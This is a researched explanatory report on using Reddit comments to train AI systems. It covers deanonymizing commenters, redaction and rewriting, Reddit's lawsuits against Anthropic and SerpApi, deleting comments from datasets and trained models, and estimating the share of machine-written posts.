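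Deleting usernames protects people better than replacing them with codes, because it removes the link between an account's comments. Khan and colleagues found that single comments by one account do not cluster together, and LUAR did much worse with one blog post than with five. But a single comment can still reveal a home town, and its exact wording remains in the public archives next to its username. Deleting usernames also makes a dataset useless for nearly all the personalisation described earlier.

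Dropping rare users, such as accounts with few comments, follows an older rule for releasing databases, which is to remove or blur any record that stands out. The evidence suggests that this does not protect commenters well. Andrews and Bishop's network recognised accounts outside its training data almost as well as those in it, so leaving a person out does not stop a model from recognising them. Dropping accounts with little text also keeps the ones that are easiest to match, as the film results show. LUAR's million accounts were selected with such a cut, although Khan and colleagues made it to get enough text for each person.

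Rewriting the text addresses the problem at its source, but simple redaction does not remove enough. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaces places, people, organisations, dates and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, even though the tool had deleted the place names it found. Across the five attributes tested, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the labels that people found easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, a group with fewer than 25 labels. The tool removes facts that people state but leaves those they imply, such as a location implied by mentioning a hook turn.

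A language model can rewrite more thoroughly. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) compares ordinary paraphrasing with rewriting that targets the clues an identifying system relied on, and checks that the text keeps nearly the same meaning. The paper calls the targeted method practical, but it concerns articles, which are longer than most comments. A rewrite that keeps the meaning can hide oak's spelling and punctuation but still mention that oak bakes bread, owns two cats and lives near a certain bridge, and a system that works from content can use those facts. A thorough rewrite also removes the writing habits that make the comments useful to a developer who wants a model to sound like real people.

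Staab and colleagues found that refusals by language models gave little protection. Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, and many of those refusals concerned comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence. The deanonymization researchers suggest that websites limit automated access and bulk downloads, but this would not remove copies of the Pushshift archive that already circulate. Users who delete old comments cannot be sure that the comments disappear from those copies, which is one reason deletion became an issue in Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic.

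## Reddit v. Anthropic: licences, deleted posts and machine-written comments

Until 2023, anyone could copy nearly every public Reddit comment without asking or paying Reddit, and most of the training sets described so far depended on this. Pushshift collected the comments through Reddit's API, the interface other programs use to request data from the site. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of the API. In May, it cut off Pushshift, which it later allowed to serve only subreddit moderators. Dolma's Reddit data ends in March 2023, the month before the announcement.

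From July 2023, Reddit charged 24 cents per 1,000 API requests. This was too expensive for independent Reddit apps, whose users generated billions of requests. The developer of Apollo, one of the most popular, expected a bill of about $20 million a year and closed the app. But the price would hardly have deterred a company that wanted the text, because at 100 comments per request, the 5.6 billion comments in Pushshift's 2019 archive would have cost about $13,400. Reddit's terms are the stronger barrier, because they forbid training models on users' posts without permission.

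Researchers can still use the API for free for non-commercial work, at a limited rate that suits a study of a few subreddits. For older comments, many rely on copies of the Pushshift files, which still circulate on file-sharing services. Volunteers have added later months to these files, and Reddit has no practical way to recall the copies.

Companies that want a lawful, continuous supply of Reddit data need a licence. Reddit signed one with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI that May. The contracts are confidential, but according to eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission*, they bar the companies from using deleted posts and from targeting advertisements directly at Reddit users. Bloomberg reported that one of the deals might be worth $60 million.

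### Five claims, none of them for copyright

Reddit sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, in a California state court on 4 June 2025, bringing five claims under California law. None was for copyright infringement, which Reddit could not have claimed for most posts. US law lets only a copyright's owner or an exclusive licensee sue over copying, and Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they write and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence.

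The table summarises the allegations in Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025). The last column gives federal judge Trina Thompson's later reasons for treating each claim as more than a complaint about copying, as summarised by the law firm Loeb & Loeb in *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026).

| Claim | What Reddit alleges | What goes beyond copying |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic accepted the user agreement whenever its bots visited, then scraped posts for commercial use | limits on how visitors may access the site |
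| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic took for nothing what its competitors pay for | bypassing technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property) | the bots used up server capacity | bypassing technical safeguards |
| Tortious interference with contract | Anthropic kept Reddit from honouring its privacy promises to users | the users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic trespassed, interfered and falsely said that it had stopped scraping | the trespass, the interference and the false statements |

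Reddit has strong evidence that Anthropic trained on its users' comments. In a December 2021 paper, Anthropic's researchers described building 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit. In each pair, they labelled the comment sequence whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. The Stanford SHP dataset later used a similar method that also took posting times into account. Anthropic's researchers also listed more than fifty subreddits that they thought had the best data, including r/changemyview. But the paper is weak evidence of scraping, since in 2021 anyone could download the comments from Pushshift without visiting Reddit.

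The evidence of scraping concerns a later period. In July 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had been on the company's block list for web crawling since mid-May. Reddit alleges, citing its logs, that Anthropic's bots accessed the site more than 100,000 times in the months after that. PYMNTS reports that the count includes attempted visits, and quotes Anthropic's response: "We disagree with Reddit's claims and will defend ourselves vigorously." No court has examined the logs. If each visit had fetched one thread, 100,000 visits would have covered about 0.015% of the 652 million posts in Pushshift's 2019 archive. The figure is therefore much more useful for judging whether Anthropic's statement was true than for estimating how much text the company took.

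Reddit also cites Claude's answers about its own training. Claude reportedly confirmed that it had trained on Reddit data and said that it could not tell whether particular data came from deleted posts. Neither answer proves much, because a language model cannot look through its training data and produces such answers in the same way as any other text. The second answer would also be true of a model trained under a licence.

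According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Reddit is seeking money and has also asked the court to make Anthropic delete every dataset and model that contains Reddit content and stop selling any model trained on Reddit data.

### Copyright law or contract law

Anthropic moved the case to federal court on 3 July 2025, arguing that all or part of every claim except trespass to chattels was about copyright. The federal Copyright Act preempts (overrides) a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of material copyright covers and protects a right equivalent to one copyright grants, such as the right to make copies. A claim survives if it requires proof of an extra element that changes its nature. In a September 2025 filing, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues for keeping Reddit data scraping lawsuit in federal court* (2025), Anthropic said Reddit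 was complaining about copying without payment, which it called "a quintessential copyright claim".

The choice of law matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies defend training on books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to claims for breach of contract. Reddit argued that whether a company may steal books from a shop is a separate question from whether it may train on books it bought. The comparison is imperfect because the shop loses a stolen book, while Reddit still has every comment a bot copies. Reddit says it lost server capacity, control over its users' data and licence fees. Of these, the claim for lost fees most resembles a copyright complaint.

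Judge Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order signed on 28 March 2026 and entered on 30 March. She agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's content is the kind of work that copyright covers, but found that each of the five claims requires an element that a copyright claim does not, so the Copyright Act does not preempt them. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) concludes that preemption may not protect AI companies from state-law claims over scraping, which makes user agreements more important.

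The order decided only which court would hear the case. Judge Thompson wrote that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", and that Anthropic had knowingly disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that these statements rest on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer on the merits. Federal judges must also resolve any doubt about their jurisdiction in favour of the state court, which helped Reddit. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer accepted that the user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping. He described the contract as "an allegation of a bargain".

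Anthropic could therefore raise preemption again, and in June 2026 it did so in a demurrer, a request to dismiss a complaint on legal grounds even if its factual allegations are true. According to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026), the company said that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with," those in the Copyright Act. The conflict is plausible, because if the user agreement can forbid copying that copyright law would allow as fair use, a website can give itself more control over its users' writing than the writers have.

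Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court heard nearly two hours of argument on the demurrer on 12 August 2026 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule, according to Miller (*Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, 2026). In late September, Rijo wrote that Anthropic had still not had to answer the allegations on the merits. If Anthropic wins on every claim, Reddit will have little left to sue over, because it owns the copyright only in what its own staff wrote. Users could sue, but most are pseudonymous and few are likely to have registered a copyright in a comment.

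### Reddit comments copied from Google

In October 2025, Reddit brought a second case in a New York federal court, against the AI search service Perplexity and three companies that sell scraping tools. Reddit alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that the three companies could not get past its own defences, so they copied Reddit text from Google's search results, opening almost three billion such pages in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also says that it tracked marked data from Google's results into Perplexity's answers, and that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

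Reddit's suit over Google scraping relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure in this case is SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors. SerpApi, one of the scraping companies, objected that Reddit has only a non-exclusive licence to users' posts (PPC Land, *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping*).

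In July 2026, the judge let most of the case go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he read the law as allowing anyone injured by a violation to sue, even if they don't own the copyright. The defendants also argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that anyone can read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises faces and opens only for residents. He has not decided whether the allegations are true.

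He did dismiss Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition under New York law, because he thought they were about copying and bypassing a technical barrier added no extra element. Four months earlier, Judge Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about claims with the same names. The cases involve different state laws and different facts, since Reddit accuses Anthropic of accessing Reddit's own servers in breach of its user agreement. Still, the disagreement shows that Reddit's position in California is uncertain.

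Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that Reddit's New York case is about other people's copyrights and another company's website, and that a win for Reddit would threaten search engines and archives, which also depend on programs that read public pages. The July ruling rejected the first objection at this stage but makes the second more serious. If a test that only blocks bots counts as a lock, a researcher who writes a program to get around one could break federal law by copying text that anyone can read. Pushshift would probably not have been at risk in 2015, because it used an interface that Reddit offered to programs.

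### Deleting a comment from a dataset

Reddit says its licensees must connect to its Compliance API, which notifies them when a user deletes a post or comment, and must then delete their own copies. Reddit alleges that Anthropic has no such mechanism, so something a person wrote "during a moment of vulnerability" and later deleted could stay in Anthropic's servers and models.

Deleting a comment from a raw archive is easy because each record has its own identifier, but removing it from training examples is harder. The iron-pan thread yields four context-response pairs, and oak's comment A about bacon is in all of them, once as the response and three times as context. A developer who deletes A must drop the first pair, then either drop the other three or keep fern's and moss's replies with A missing from the context. The developer must also have recorded which comments went into each pair.

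Data derived from comments is even harder to trace. If A had contained "I cook for my two sons", that sentence might appear in a persona, and a language model might have reworded it in a profile or a flashcard. No part of a user vector corresponds to A alone. If oak closes the account but leaves the comments up, a licensee that wants its data to match Reddit must keep the text but remove the username label from everything oak wrote.

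People with a copy of the Pushshift files get no such notifications. A researcher can look up each comment again and drop those that have disappeared, but this requires access to Reddit and misses later deletions.

### Deleting a comment from a model

A trained model does not store comments as records. Training changes its weights θ a little after each example or batch x:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x_t,\theta_t)$$

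where ℓ is the error on that example, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. The calculation at each step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so a comment also affects what the model learns from everything after it.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards the example's value. The first example is 4 and moves the weight to 2. The second is 2, so the weight stays at 2. Without the first example, the second would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. If the developer tries to delete the first example by undoing its step of 2, the weight becomes 0 instead of 1. The only sure way to get the right weight is to train again without the deleted example.

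Retraining a large model for every deleted comment would be extremely expensive. One way to reduce the cost is to divide the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. But 100 deletions spread at random would almost certainly require retraining all ten, and each model would learn from only a tenth of the data.

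A method that takes less computation is to train the finished model briefly so that it is less likely to produce the deleted text. A tester can then check that the model no longer completes the sentence, but showing that it will not reveal the same fact in other words is much harder. The training can also damage harmless abilities, much as strong steering did in the experiments with 4chan text.

In practice, a licence lets a deletion take effect in the next model. Reddit's description of the licences refers to removing deleted content from "AI training sets", which developers can do. As far as Reddit has described the terms publicly, they do not require Google or OpenAI to remove that content's influence from a finished model. The licensed companies are therefore better placed than Anthropic to respect a deletion before training, but not afterwards. The risk from one ordinary comment is probably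 small, because models seldom memorise word for word text that appears only once in their training data. The risk is greater for text that other people have quoted and reposted.

Deletion works better in systems like Perplexity's, which look up text when someone asks a question. If the operator deletes the stored comment, the next answer cannot quote it. When the New York judge allowed Reddit to sue, he gave particular weight to the harm caused when deleted posts remain available, noting that the ability to delete posts helps people speak openly about subjects such as addiction and trauma.

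### How much of Reddit is machine-written?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months before Reddit cut Pushshift off, so the original archive consists almost entirely of comments from before people could use ChatGPT to write them. The comments that Google and OpenAI now license include newer ones, which may be machine-written.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) ran a detector for AI-generated text over about 2.4 million posts from three websites. On Reddit, the share that the detector attributed to AI rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in October 2024. It rose to 37% on Medium, a blogging site, and to 39% on Quora, a question site.

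The first Reddit figure dates from before ChatGPT, so most of it is probably human writing that the detector misjudged. Given the share f of posts that a detector flags, the true share π of machine-written posts is

$$\pi=\frac{f-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where FPR is the share of human posts that it flags by mistake and TPR is the share of machine-written posts that it catches. If the false positive rate was 1.31% throughout and the detector caught 90% of machine-written posts, the true share in October 2024 was about 1.3%, roughly half the published figure. If it caught only half of them, the true share was about 2.3%. The share has probably risen since, because chatbots have become cheaper and more people use them. It also must vary a great deal between subreddits, and one average for the whole site hides that.

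Detector errors that hardly affect an estimate of how many comments are machine-written matter more when the detector is used to filter comments. Suppose that 2% of a million comments are machine-written, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1.31%. It would remove 18,000 machine-written comments and about 12,800 human ones, so more than two in five of the removed comments would be human. Short comments also give a detector less evidence, and most Reddit comments are short. If the false positives fall mainly on people who write in a particular way, as they did with the toxicity classifiers, the filter would remove those people's comments disproportionately.

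### Filters and labels made for older bots

The bot filters of 2020 relied on usernames, repeated text and lists of known accounts, but a language model can write a new comment every time, under any name. The University of Zurich's accounts on r/ChangeMyView would have passed most of these checks. Vote-based filters may even favour comments like theirs, because readers are likely to upvote comments that convince them.

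Reddit has focused its response mainly on accounts. In May 2025, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that it would use outside services to check that users are human without learning their names. Such checks could make it much harder to run many fake accounts, but a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's reply. Reddit also has information about each account's connections and behaviour that developers training on the comments may never see.

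Machine-written comments weaken username labels in a new way. If the users oak and fern both have the same chatbot polish their comments, contrastive training will push apart texts that share a style, and the network will have to rely on topic to tell them apart. If oak starts using the chatbot in 2024, the label will cover two styles, much as it does when someone sells an account.

Machine-written accounts are a worse problem for personas, because the life an account describes can be invented. Facebook's four rules would keep a sentence such as "I work as a trauma counsellor" as a fact about the user, and so would a language model prompted to extract facts from the account's history. People have always lied on Reddit, but one operator can now easily run many accounts with consistent false biographies.

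Developers who need reliable labels can limit their data to comments from before November 2022. These can come from older bots and shared accounts, but almost none come from a modern chatbot. Such a dataset contains no slang, events or new users from later years. It also includes comments that people have since deleted, unless the developer checks for and removes them.
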